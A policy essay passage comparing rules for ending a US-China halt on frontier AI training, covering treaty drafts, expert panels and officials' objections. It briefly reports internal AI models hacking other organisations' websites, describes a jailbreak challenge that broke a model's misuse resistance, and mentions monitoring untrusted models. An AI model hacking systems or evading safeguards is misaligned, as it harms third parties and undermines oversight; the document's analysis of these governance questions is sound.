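"Very certain" is also a demanding standard, with no test for whether it has been met. Much of the evidence would come from the AI systems whose trustworthiness was in doubt. Plan A would keep them in guarded data centres, with models from other companies and countries monitoring them, so that people could use their work before fully trusting them. Nate Soares of MIRI, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, expects people who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Soares still sees some hope in attempting Plan A, because it might produce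 evidence that would persuade world leaders to switch to a complete halt.

### Bargaining to start a halt

Plan A also assumes that China would want a deal in 2029 because it would be losing the race. The critic is less sure, since China already leads in batteries, robots, electricity generation and much else. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

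Members of the AI Futures Project have since argued for acting before such a deal exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, favours introducing American regulation first and then inviting China to match it, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Lifland went further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), a response to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

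If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Until the two countries reached an agreement, one government could therefore end the pause alone by deciding that the talks had failed. This is sensible at first, because a country can hardly give its rival a veto before the rival has promised anything. But an American government under pressure from its AI companies would be tempted to declare the talks a failure too early.

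### Finke's five-year deadline

Finke would write an end date into the agreement. The proposal assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on the computation that developers can use for training, and it would work like this:

1. The cap applies for five years. During that time the parties set up an organisation to work out when it would be safe to raise it.
2. The organisation proposes relaxation conditions. These have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
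3. If the parties accept the conditions, the organisation judges when the world has met them, and the cap can then rise.
4. If the parties have not agreed on conditions after five years, they can agree to a two-year extension. Otherwise the agreement ends.

A party could also withdraw early, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

Finke's proposal draws on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised to research the problem before they agreed on specific restrictions. Finke would impose restrictions immediately, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, and set the conditions for lifting them later. After a few years under the cap, governments should know more about what safety requires. Governments would also have to approve the conditions, a requirement Finke includes to prevent an organisation from setting them too strictly or too loosely.

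With the deadline, the halt ends if the two countries deadlock, whereas under the MIRI draft it continues. If the United States wanted to resume training after five years and China did not, the United States could reject the proposed conditions, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end.

At its best, a five-year deadline would make both sides compromise. Finke assumes that the signatories regard AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. If they still felt that way after five years, both would dread an uncontrolled race and have a reason to accept imperfect conditions to prevent it. But if one government had stopped being afraid, it would have no reason to compromise. Governments should also be more willing to sign, since they would be giving up frontier training for five years rather than indefinitely.

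A known end date also lets people prepare for it. Finke warns that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could spend its last years getting ready to expand, and that lobbyists could focus on the renewal decision. If companies were allowed to build data centres during the cap, they could start enormous training runs the day it ended. To prevent this, the parties might have to limit preparations too, which would be harder to enforce.

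### How Finke rates the ways to end a halt

None of the eight earlier treaties and treaty systems that Finke examined, including the main nuclear arms agreements and the Paris Agreement on climate change, specifies a test that would end it because it had achieved its purpose. Finke therefore assesses possible conditions against four criteria, in order of importance:

- Accuracy: the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper or somebody tries to keep the limits in place unnecessarily.
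- Preservation of sovereignty: a government has a plausible way out if its view of the danger changes.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell when the world has met the condition, from evidence that all the parties trust.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

The ratings are Finke's own judgements, not measurements:

| Condition for lifting the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
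|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions agreed later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

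The MIRI draft comes closest to the first row. Finke rates this row medium for accuracy because consent may be a sign that the danger has fallen, but the limits could also outlast the danger. It scores low for sovereignty because a government would find it hard to get out of the agreement, and Finke expects a government that feels trapped to be more likely to break it.

No condition in the table scores high for both accuracy and verifiability. The only one with high accuracy is progress in preparedness, which includes alignment research and society's ability to cope with AI, but it is hard to measure. An absence of incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could deliberately cause an incident. An incident-free period might also never occur. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

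Finke puts accuracy first, yet the proposal falls back on a fixed end date, which scores low on accuracy. If the organisation did its job, governments would replace the date with a better test. But if they could not agree on that test, the cap would lapse after five years, whether or not AI had become safer. This is the plan's most serious weakness, because governments are most likely to disagree when the evidence is unclear.

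### Letting some of the signatories decide

NATO has 32 members, so Finke's agreement would have 33 parties including China. If all of them had to accept the relaxation conditions, any one of them, such as Luxembourg, could block the conditions. Finke therefore suggests a variation that would let a chosen subset of signatories move the agreement to its next phase.

The choice of subset would determine who had a veto. If the subset were the United States and China, the agreement would have a two-key rule for choosing the conditions, backed by a deadline. If any three-quarters of the signatories were enough, 25 countries could decide, and the NATO members could adopt conditions over China's objection. China would presumably refuse to sign unless the text named it as a member of the subset. The United States would want the same protection if many more countries later joined.

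Finke's version with both powers in the subset differs from MIRI's in when the US and China use their vetoes. They would have to agree on the test for a restart, but the organisation would decide whether the world had met it, so neither country could block a restart because it had fallen behind in the race or wanted a trade concession. This only helps if they can agree on a precise test. If the condition were "adequate progress on alignment", they would have the same argument again when the organisation decided.

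### Leaving the decision to scientists and the public

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Under these conditions, governments' consent alone would not be enough to lift the ban. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories.

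Tying the decision to scientific opinion would make it harder for the US and Chinese leaders to end the halt for the sake of faster growth, or for one of them to prolong it as a bargaining chip.

The statement doesn't specify who would certify that its conditions were met. Suppose a survey found that 85% of American specialists but only 40% of Chinese specialists thought training could safely resume. With equal numbers from each country, the overall figure would be 62.5%. That would be enough to lift the halt under a treaty that defined consensus as 60% overall, but not under one that required 60% in each country. The second rule would also give each government a kind of veto, since each could influence what its own scientists felt free to say.

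There is probably no expert consensus to certify yet. Finke recommends surveying American and Chinese AI experts about the risks and how best to address them, but expects that a survey now would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority. Finke thinks views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

Public support raises the same difficulty. Americans could express it through opinion polls or a vote in Congress. China has no competitive national elections, so its government would in practice decide whether the Chinese public had agreed. A treaty that required public support in both countries would therefore give China's leaders their veto back, and they would be very unlikely to accept one that counted only the public in countries with free elections.

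### AI safety institutes as judges

Official testing bodies could instead make the decision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train above a certain amount of computation only under strict oversight, including audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

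This proposal is mainly a rule for stopping. Training would continue until the institutes objected, whereas under a halt no training could start until somebody approved it. If the institutes did order a pause, they would be the obvious choice to decide when to end it, because they would have technical staff, access to models and a record of earlier tests, which a president deciding under political pressure would lack.

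But safety institutes answer to governments. If the American and Chinese institutes both had to certify that training was safe, resuming would still in effect require both governments' consent, given through their scientists. If a majority of institutes could decide, either country might be outvoted. China would have more reason to worry, because it was not among the ten founding members of the existing international network of institutes in November 2024.

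Independent experts might not solve this. Finke considers a council that estimates how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, with and without the agreement. A government could accept the council's estimates and still reject its conclusion, perhaps because it cared more about unemployment or was more willing to take risks. A government that foresaw such a disagreement might refuse to sign.

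A council could answer narrower questions instead. Finke suggests that the parties could list unsolved problems in AI safety, as mathematicians have done in their own field. One item might require a proof that a certain kind of AI could not produce harmful output. Another might require that researchers be able to explain a model's output completely from the concepts it uses internally.

Tests of this kind are easier to judge, but a model can pass one and still be unsafe. Finke describes a company that tried to make a model resist misuse. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make it give harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have treated the model as safe.

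### Where the vetoes come back

The two governments would still have to appoint the experts, agree on the test and give the experts access to evidence. Either could obstruct any of these steps. The test itself could also give a country the power to obstruct by accident. In Finke's example, if the test required a global AI project that included a particular country, that country could prolong the halt by staying out of the project.

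Within a single country, the law can give experts authority over AI training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts for an American government AI project, empowered by Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models. If the project's leaders ignored the board, a court could in principle stop them. No legislature can make laws for both the United States and China, so an international board would have authority only as long as both governments respected it.

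A treaty could still make an expert finding difficult to block by letting it take effect unless both governments rejected it. World Trade Organization rulings similarly become binding unless every member agrees to reject them. But the United States blocked that system another way, by refusing to approve new judges for the appeals body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. An AI treaty would need a rule for filling vacancies among the experts when one government refused to cooperate.

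An expert finding would be useful even if governments could reject it. If a respected panel published its evidence and concluded that training was safe, a Chinese government that still refused consent would have to explain why to its own scientists and to other countries. The US and Chinese governments would also have to explain themselves if they both wanted to restart against the panel's advice.

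### One disagreement under every rule

The rules differ most when one government wants to resume and the other does not. Suppose a halt begins on 1 January 2030. In mid-2034 American officials conclude that companies can safely train models with 10²⁶ FLOP. An independent panel agrees in July 2036, but the Chinese government does not agree until July 2038. Both countries keep their promises throughout.

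| Rule | When frontier training resumes | What decides the date |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | July 2038 | China's consent |
| Bargaining, as in Plan A | Any time from mid-2034 to July 2038 | How hard each side pushes |
| Finke's deadline, no extension | January 2035 | The agreement expires |
| Finke's deadline, with an extension | January 2037 | The extension expires |
| Finke's variation, if a subset without China adopts the test | July 2036 | The organisation follows the panel |
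| Binding expert finding | July 2036 | The panel's decision |
| Expert finding that both governments must accept | July 2038 | China's acceptance |
| Statement on Superintelligence | July 2036 at the earliest | Scientific consensus and public support |

The Plan A row leaves out the worst case, in which talks fail and one government disables the other's chips. Training could then not resume until the two countries had replaced the chips. The Statement's date could also be much later, since one panel's finding is not a broad consensus and persuading the public might take longer.

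Comparing the dates also leaves out a difference in how much training companies could do. Under the MIRI draft, the governments could raise the cap to 10²⁶ FLOP and leave it there. When Finke's agreement expired, the cap would disappear. Unless their own governments stopped them, companies could then train at 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ FLOP, far above the 10²⁶ that the United States would have thought was safe.

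If China never changed its mind, the MIRI halt would never end. Finke's deadline would still expire in January 2035, and a binding panel would still allow training in July 2036. If instead China were ready in mid-2034 and the United States were reluctant until July 2038, the dates under the MIRI draft, the deadline and the binding panel would stay the same. Under Plan A, the restart would probably come later, because the United States has far more computing power and could hold out longer.

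## The case against giving a rival state a veto

No US or Chinese official seems to have responded to the idea of giving the other government a veto over resuming training. Officials have talked about pauses, guardrails and AI agreements in general, so some of their objections apply to a mutual veto more directly than others.

### Objections in the United States

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, rejected a pause at a public event on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this is an objection to stopping alone. A rule requiring both countries' consent to resume training would apply only once both had stopped, so the remark counts against it only as doubt that China would agree to a halt and keep to it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing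 the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report in favour of talks on slowing AI down, suggests the remark could mean that Chinese cooperation might change the American position, or that the position might stay the same anyway.

Bessent's later comments point to the second reading. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Anyone who regards the lead as a defence would see a halt as harmful even if China complied fully.

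Other officials object to international rules of any kind. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He was responding to an agreement only to hold talks and exchange warnings. A treaty that let Chinese inspectors refuse an American training run would presumably provoke a much stronger reaction.

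Some members of Congress want tougher limits on what American companies can sell to China, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. A senator could consistently support both those limits and a halt. But a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents in a full Senate could keep the United States out.

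How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on the kind of halt. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A for giving Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and expects Washington to find this unacceptable. A MIRI-style halt would not make companies publish their research, but it would still give China time. Unless the agreement also restricted chipmaking, China could spend a ten-year halt improving its chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, but much of that gap could close before anyone trained another frontier model.

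Inspections would also expose technology that the US government guards closely. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. A government that bars Chinese users from a model is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read training code. Friedman adds that either side could use inspections to collect intelligence.

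Some of the evidence about danger is secret too. A June executive order set up a process for using a classified benchmark to test how well advanced models can hack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that public thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. To persuade China that a restart was too dangerous, American officials might have to show it test results they withhold from their own public.

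On compliance, Friedman argues that the Chinese state is good at financing infrastructure and directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits or truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. Plan A, which Friedman also cites, estimates a roughly 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That figure covers failure from any cause, so it is evidence that such deals are fragile but only weak evidence that China in particular would cheat.

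### Sceptics who still want to work with China

Several analysts favour cooperation with China on AI safety but oppose or doubt binding agreements. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without either side making concessions. They would not seek a treaty or even shared norms. Restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the two countries trust each other more.

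In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. Sheehan proposes that each country make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and argues that a government that takes up safety work as a half-hearted concession will do it badly. The same problem could arise late in a halt. A government that no longer believed in the halt, and stayed in it only because its rival could veto resuming training, would have little desire to police its own companies.

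Both articles offer advice for the 2026 talks, not for a halt, and Sheehan accepts that the modest approach might not be enough as the technology advances. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, would already go further. He wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, but would also accept "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" as part of an agreement that constrained China. Someone who wants the US to stay ahead can therefore support some mutual limits, though modest constraints would give China much less power than a veto.

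### Objections in China

Chinese objections focus on who would write the rules. Cai Cuihong, who helps to run an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May 2026 that China would not passively accept risk assessments and compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. Cai also warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises Cai's essay. A two-key rule would partly address these objections by giving China an equal say over the rules. But the MIRI draft would also restrict research and require American approval for fairly small Chinese training runs, which is close to what Cai warned about.

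Friedman argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks of AI and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to a stronger international project that exposed sensitive research, limited military development and weakened the Communist Party's control at home. The Party would find some of MIRI's provisions particularly hard to accept, such as promising not to hide things from American monitoring and protecting Chinese whistleblowers who reported violations.

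Chinese commentators also suspect that limits would preserve an American advantage. Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV posted two principles for discussing AI with the United States, which many observers took as Beijing's conditions. The first was to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States should prove its rules worked on its own companies before asking China to restrict models. CCTV suggested investigations and third-party audits of American companies, the Center for American Progress reports.

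The first condition would be very hard to apply to a halt on frontier training. The same run could produce a dangerous hacking tool and a better product for ordinary businesses, so stopping it would affect both security and competition. China is also weaker in hardware than in models. If a halt froze each country's stock of chips, Chinese companies would stay at around 5% of the world's AI computing power, and a Chinese official could reasonably describe that as containment presented as a safety measure. The United States strengthened this suspicion by further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

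### The United Nations and the two-power council

China says it prefers the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance, but on 28 September 2026 its foreign ministry said it would also keep talking to the United States through their AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In November, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed "closed and exclusive small circles", as 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

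Mao's criticism answered a question about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, not about a partnership between China and the United States. But it would be awkward for China to join a two-country council after making that criticism. Cai argues more generally that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. China has also launched its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and might prefer to build on that.

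Not every Chinese institution sees a conflict here. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued in May that only China and the United States had the capacity and resources to lead the world towards an effective framework. The two powers could reconcile these positions by agreeing on the rules first and then taking them to the United Nations. But their vetoes over a restart would be hard to defend there if every other country had to obey the limits without a vote.

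### Does China think it needs a deal?

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote on 12 May that a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the US and China was "unrealistic". Xiao would start with narrow areas where both countries face the same risk. They would hold exchanges on safety testing, rehearse an AI emergency, and agree on terminology and ways to communicate about incidents. A training halt that either country could prolong would be much more sweeping than any of these measures.

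Xiao's reasons are very different from Bessent's. Xiao considers the idea of an AI race deeply problematic because it increases mistrust and rewards companies and governments for neglecting safety. Xiao worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Xiao's doubt is about what the two countries can achieve together, and it could fade if relations improved or an accident frightened both of them.

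The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders believe they have their own AI companies under control and see the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This is an American guess about Chinese thinking, but it is plausible. Sheehan describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive in the world and thinks they have not dramatically slowed innovation. If Chinese leaders do believe their companies are under control, they would want restraint from American companies but see much less need for a treaty that restrained Chinese ones.

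### What each government would get in return

The simplest reply to all these objections is that each government would gain a veto as well as grant one. At present, American officials can restrain American companies and restrict chip sales, but they can't stop a Chinese company from training a model. Despite export controls, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind by Raschka's measure. A two-key rule would let the United States refuse a Chinese restart, which should appeal to officials who consider Chinese models dangerous.

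The United States and China can each already veto United Nations Security Council resolutions that the other supports, but that is a much smaller concession. A veto there stops the Council from acting and leaves each country free to act by itself. A rule requiring both countries' consent would let China stop American companies from resuming frontier AI training in their own data centres.

The exchange of vetoes may also be less equal than it looks, because a veto helps only the government that wants to wait. Suppose both governments think there is a 70% chance that the United States will be ready to restart first. The United States would then expect to be held back in seven cases out of ten and to hold China back in three. It could gain from the arrangement only if it thought a premature Chinese restart would do far more harm than a delay to its own restart.

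China, as the country that is behind, may want a deal more than the United States does, because it has far fewer chips and a halt would prevent the United States from using its larger stock to pull away. If the Center for American Progress is right about what Beijing fears, a veto over American training would also be China's most direct protection. The United States could then ask for something in exchange, such as more intrusive inspections than China would normally tolerate.

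This argument is limited, because a country that is behind wants a halt that lets it catch up. Under a two-key rule, the United States could refuse a restart to keep China in second place, and Salib expects China to reject any deal that would keep it there permanently. Given how quickly their companies have narrowed the gap, Chinese leaders might also conclude that they would do better without a halt. Friedman goes further and doubts that any acceptable bargain exists, because Washington would reject terms that let China catch up and Beijing would reject terms that protected the American lead. This criticism is strongest against Plan A, because a complete halt would create fewer gains to fight over, at least until someone proposed ending it.

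American companies are less united against restraint than the phrase "a Chinese veto over American industry" suggests. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. But the letter did not specify a mechanism, so endorsing it did not commit either company to letting a foreign government decide when training could resume.

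### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks went badly, and accounts differ on why. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society blames the offices that ran the talks on both sides, which it says lacked technical capacity and authority.

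In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement. Each government already thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. The two governments had negotiated only when and how to announce it. The talks then stopped, and the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington.

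Trump and Xi restarted the talks at their Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026, where they agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Asia Society noted afterwards that Washington had issued no matching statement.

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in New York in September, as part of a round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement, and 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* named Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the two leads. Before the session, Reuters reported that American officials were proposing to ask both countries' AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

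Xi's visit to Washington a few days later produced the incident channel and an agreement to hold another exchange. The two governments' announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical. However, the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and said both sides had agreed on the term, while the Chinese text kept "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how large an incident would justify using the channel or what a warning would contain.

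### What happened in November 2026

Expectations for the November exchange were fairly specific. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested three topics:

- how to classify AI risks and decide which count as major
- which incidents the two governments must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to
- how to fit AI governance into a wider framework in which more countries have a voice

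Bessent's plans overlapped with the first two. In a speech on 10 November, he said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plans included no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) said the talks had yet to happen and found no public statement on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

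Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

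It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange they had promised for November, since neither AsiaOne's nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions one. The leaders' statements are therefore the best evidence of what the two governments achieved that month, and they contain no agreed definition of a major risk and no agreed rule for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

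### The distance to a shared veto

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' websites. Both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their own safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. This is the closest recent example of a halt and restart. The two presidents' agreements since then would not give China a say if it happened again, though the United States might, at most, warn China.

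| What a two-key rule needs | What the two governments had by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A limit on training | No limit, and no commitment to slow down |
| A common definition of dangerous AI | A possible topic for talks |
| Evidence that both governments can examine | A plan to compare testing methods |
| Inspectors in each other's data centres | No agreement |
| A duty to wait for the other's consent | No agreement |

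The last row shows the largest gap. Every agreement the two governments have made so far leaves each free to make its own decisions. An incident channel requires a government, at most, to inform its rival, and even the promises about human control of weapons do not require either government to get the other's permission.

Neither government is well prepared to use a veto. Asia Society finds that in both countries the people who can test advanced models mostly lack the authority to act on the results, while those with authority lack the expertise. The main American testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot block a model's release. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new leader after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. In China, several ministries and a new network of technical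 institutes share the work, but none has a clear mandate to judge the risks of frontier AI. Each government would have to decide which of its agencies had the authority to declare training safe to resume before it could give its rival that assurance.

Asia Society expects the current talks to take at least one to two years to produce even a loose set of technical exchanges and confidence-building measures, probably beginning with hacking and biological weapons. These measures would cover loss of control over AI, the main danger a halt is meant to address, only in its most optimistic scenario. The Center for American Progress, which wanted to move faster, proposed that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" (CCTV's phrase) and agree to take steps to slow frontier development in response to one. Each country could still decide alone when to speed up again, but they would have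 a shared test for when to slow down, which they now lack.

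## The case against rule by two powers, and the position of allies and third states

If Washington and Beijing agreed to share a veto, nearly four in five of the world's people would live in countries without one. If the two governments restarted training too early and lost control of an AI system, the disaster could reach Brazil or Nigeria as easily as the United States. If they waited too long, Brazilians and Nigerians would go without the medicines and economic growth that better models might have produced. Their governments would have no vote on either decision. Critics call such an arrangement a G2 directorate or a condominium, which means joint rule by two powers over matters that affect others.

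Each government might also secure the other's consent by offering concessions that harm other countries. China could agree to a restart in return for weaker American support for Taiwan, for example, and Taiwan would have no way to object.

Other countries already have no vote on frontier training, and they depend heavily on American decisions. In June 2026, the US government issued an order against foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model, less than two weeks after the company had extended the model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). A two-key halt might protect third states better, because either power could stop a reckless run by the other. But it would also take away their freedom to train frontier models of their own.

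### From Bergsten's G2 to Trump's

The American economist C. Fred Bergsten first proposed a "Group of Two". *Trump’s seemingly offhand reference to a ‘G2’ hands status to China* (Tang, 2025) dates the proposal to 2005, while *“Trump-Style G2” Will Transform the International Order and U.S.-China Relations* (Kwan) traces it to a 2008 article. Bergsten thought the world could make little progress on economic problems unless its two largest economies first talked to each other. His G2 would work alongside bodies such as the G20 and would not give orders to anyone. In January 2009 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's former national security adviser, proposed an "informal G2" of equal partners that would also deal with climate change.

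The Obama administration never officially adopted the idea, partly because allies disliked it, but it worked with China in a similar way on climate change. According to Kwan, a joint US–Chinese statement in 2014 prepared the way for the Paris Agreement a year later. Nearly every country went on to join, which supports the case for two-power leadership. However, the agreement lets each country choose its own target, whereas a training halt would impose the same limit on everyone.

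The term "G2" had largely disappeared until President Trump revived it on 30 October 2025, announcing just before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea that the G2 would "be convening shortly". Trump and Xi then held three summits in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

Kwan distinguishes Trump's G2 from the original version, in which Bergsten and Brzezinski wanted the two powers to share responsibility under international rules. Trump's relies on personal deals and tends to leave each power a sphere of influence. A two-key rule would be closer to the original, because it would bind both governments to a written procedure. But the present relationship is a poor foundation for such a rule. A halt might have to last for decades, and Kwan considers Trump's G2 fragile because it has no institutions behind it and could collapse when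 either leader leaves office.

### Reactions in Asia and Europe

Trump's remark worried American allies. Mira Rapp-Hooper, a former Biden administration official whom Tang quotes, said that the term "G2" "plays very poorly in countries like Japan, Australia and India", which fear that Washington will defer to Chinese preferences in Asia. Kurt Campbell, Biden's deputy secretary of state, recalled that China had used the earlier G2 idea to make its neighbours feel insecure. Modern Diplomacy's *China-Taiwan-Japan Dynamics Puts Pressure on Trump’s G2 Gambit* (2025) adds the Philippines and Taiwan to the worried governments.

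An editorial in India's Deccan Herald warned that the new closeness between the US and China could end the Quad, a security grouping of India, Japan, Australia and the United States. But Kantha (2025), a former Indian ambassador to China, argued in *Why This Isn't a G2 Moment* that a US–Chinese duopoly was still far off, because power is spread among many countries and the main regional powers insist on their autonomy.

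Chinese officials avoided the term. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the two countries could "jointly shoulder" their responsibilities but that China would keep working for a multipolar world. A popular nationalist blog, by contrast, concluded that Europe no longer mattered, let alone Japan or India.

These reactions were mainly about trade and security, but the European complaint about AI is more specific. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed slowing frontier AI in September 2026, and eight EU countries backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. But Europe was not included when Trump and Xi discussed AI that month, as García Herrero (2026) points out in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. García Herrero expects the United States and China to manage AI incidents between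 themselves while Brussels regulates products it does not make. Many European leaders might therefore welcome a halt but object to a two-key rule for ending it.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes an effort by the leaders of Norway, Canada, France and Finland to design global controls. Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and Alexander Stubb of Finland published a two-page paper suggesting a worldwide supervisory regime, and Mark Carney of Canada proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. They are acting because they believe the United States is reluctant to address the risks. A halt controlled by the United States and China would also address those risks, but without these leaders' involvement.

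### Two chairs in Geneva

The United States has led global negotiations jointly with a rival before. It and the Soviet Union were the permanent co-chairs of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which first met in Geneva in March 1962 with five members from NATO, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned countries. The co-chairs arranged the committee's work and did much of the serious bargaining between themselves in private.

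The committee's main product was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Each superpower proposed its own draft in 1965, but they disagreed about whether NATO could share nuclear weapons with West Germany. They settled this privately, and on 24 August 1967 they presented identical drafts, with the article on inspections left blank. Countries without nuclear weapons would promise never to acquire them, while the five that had already tested them could keep theirs.

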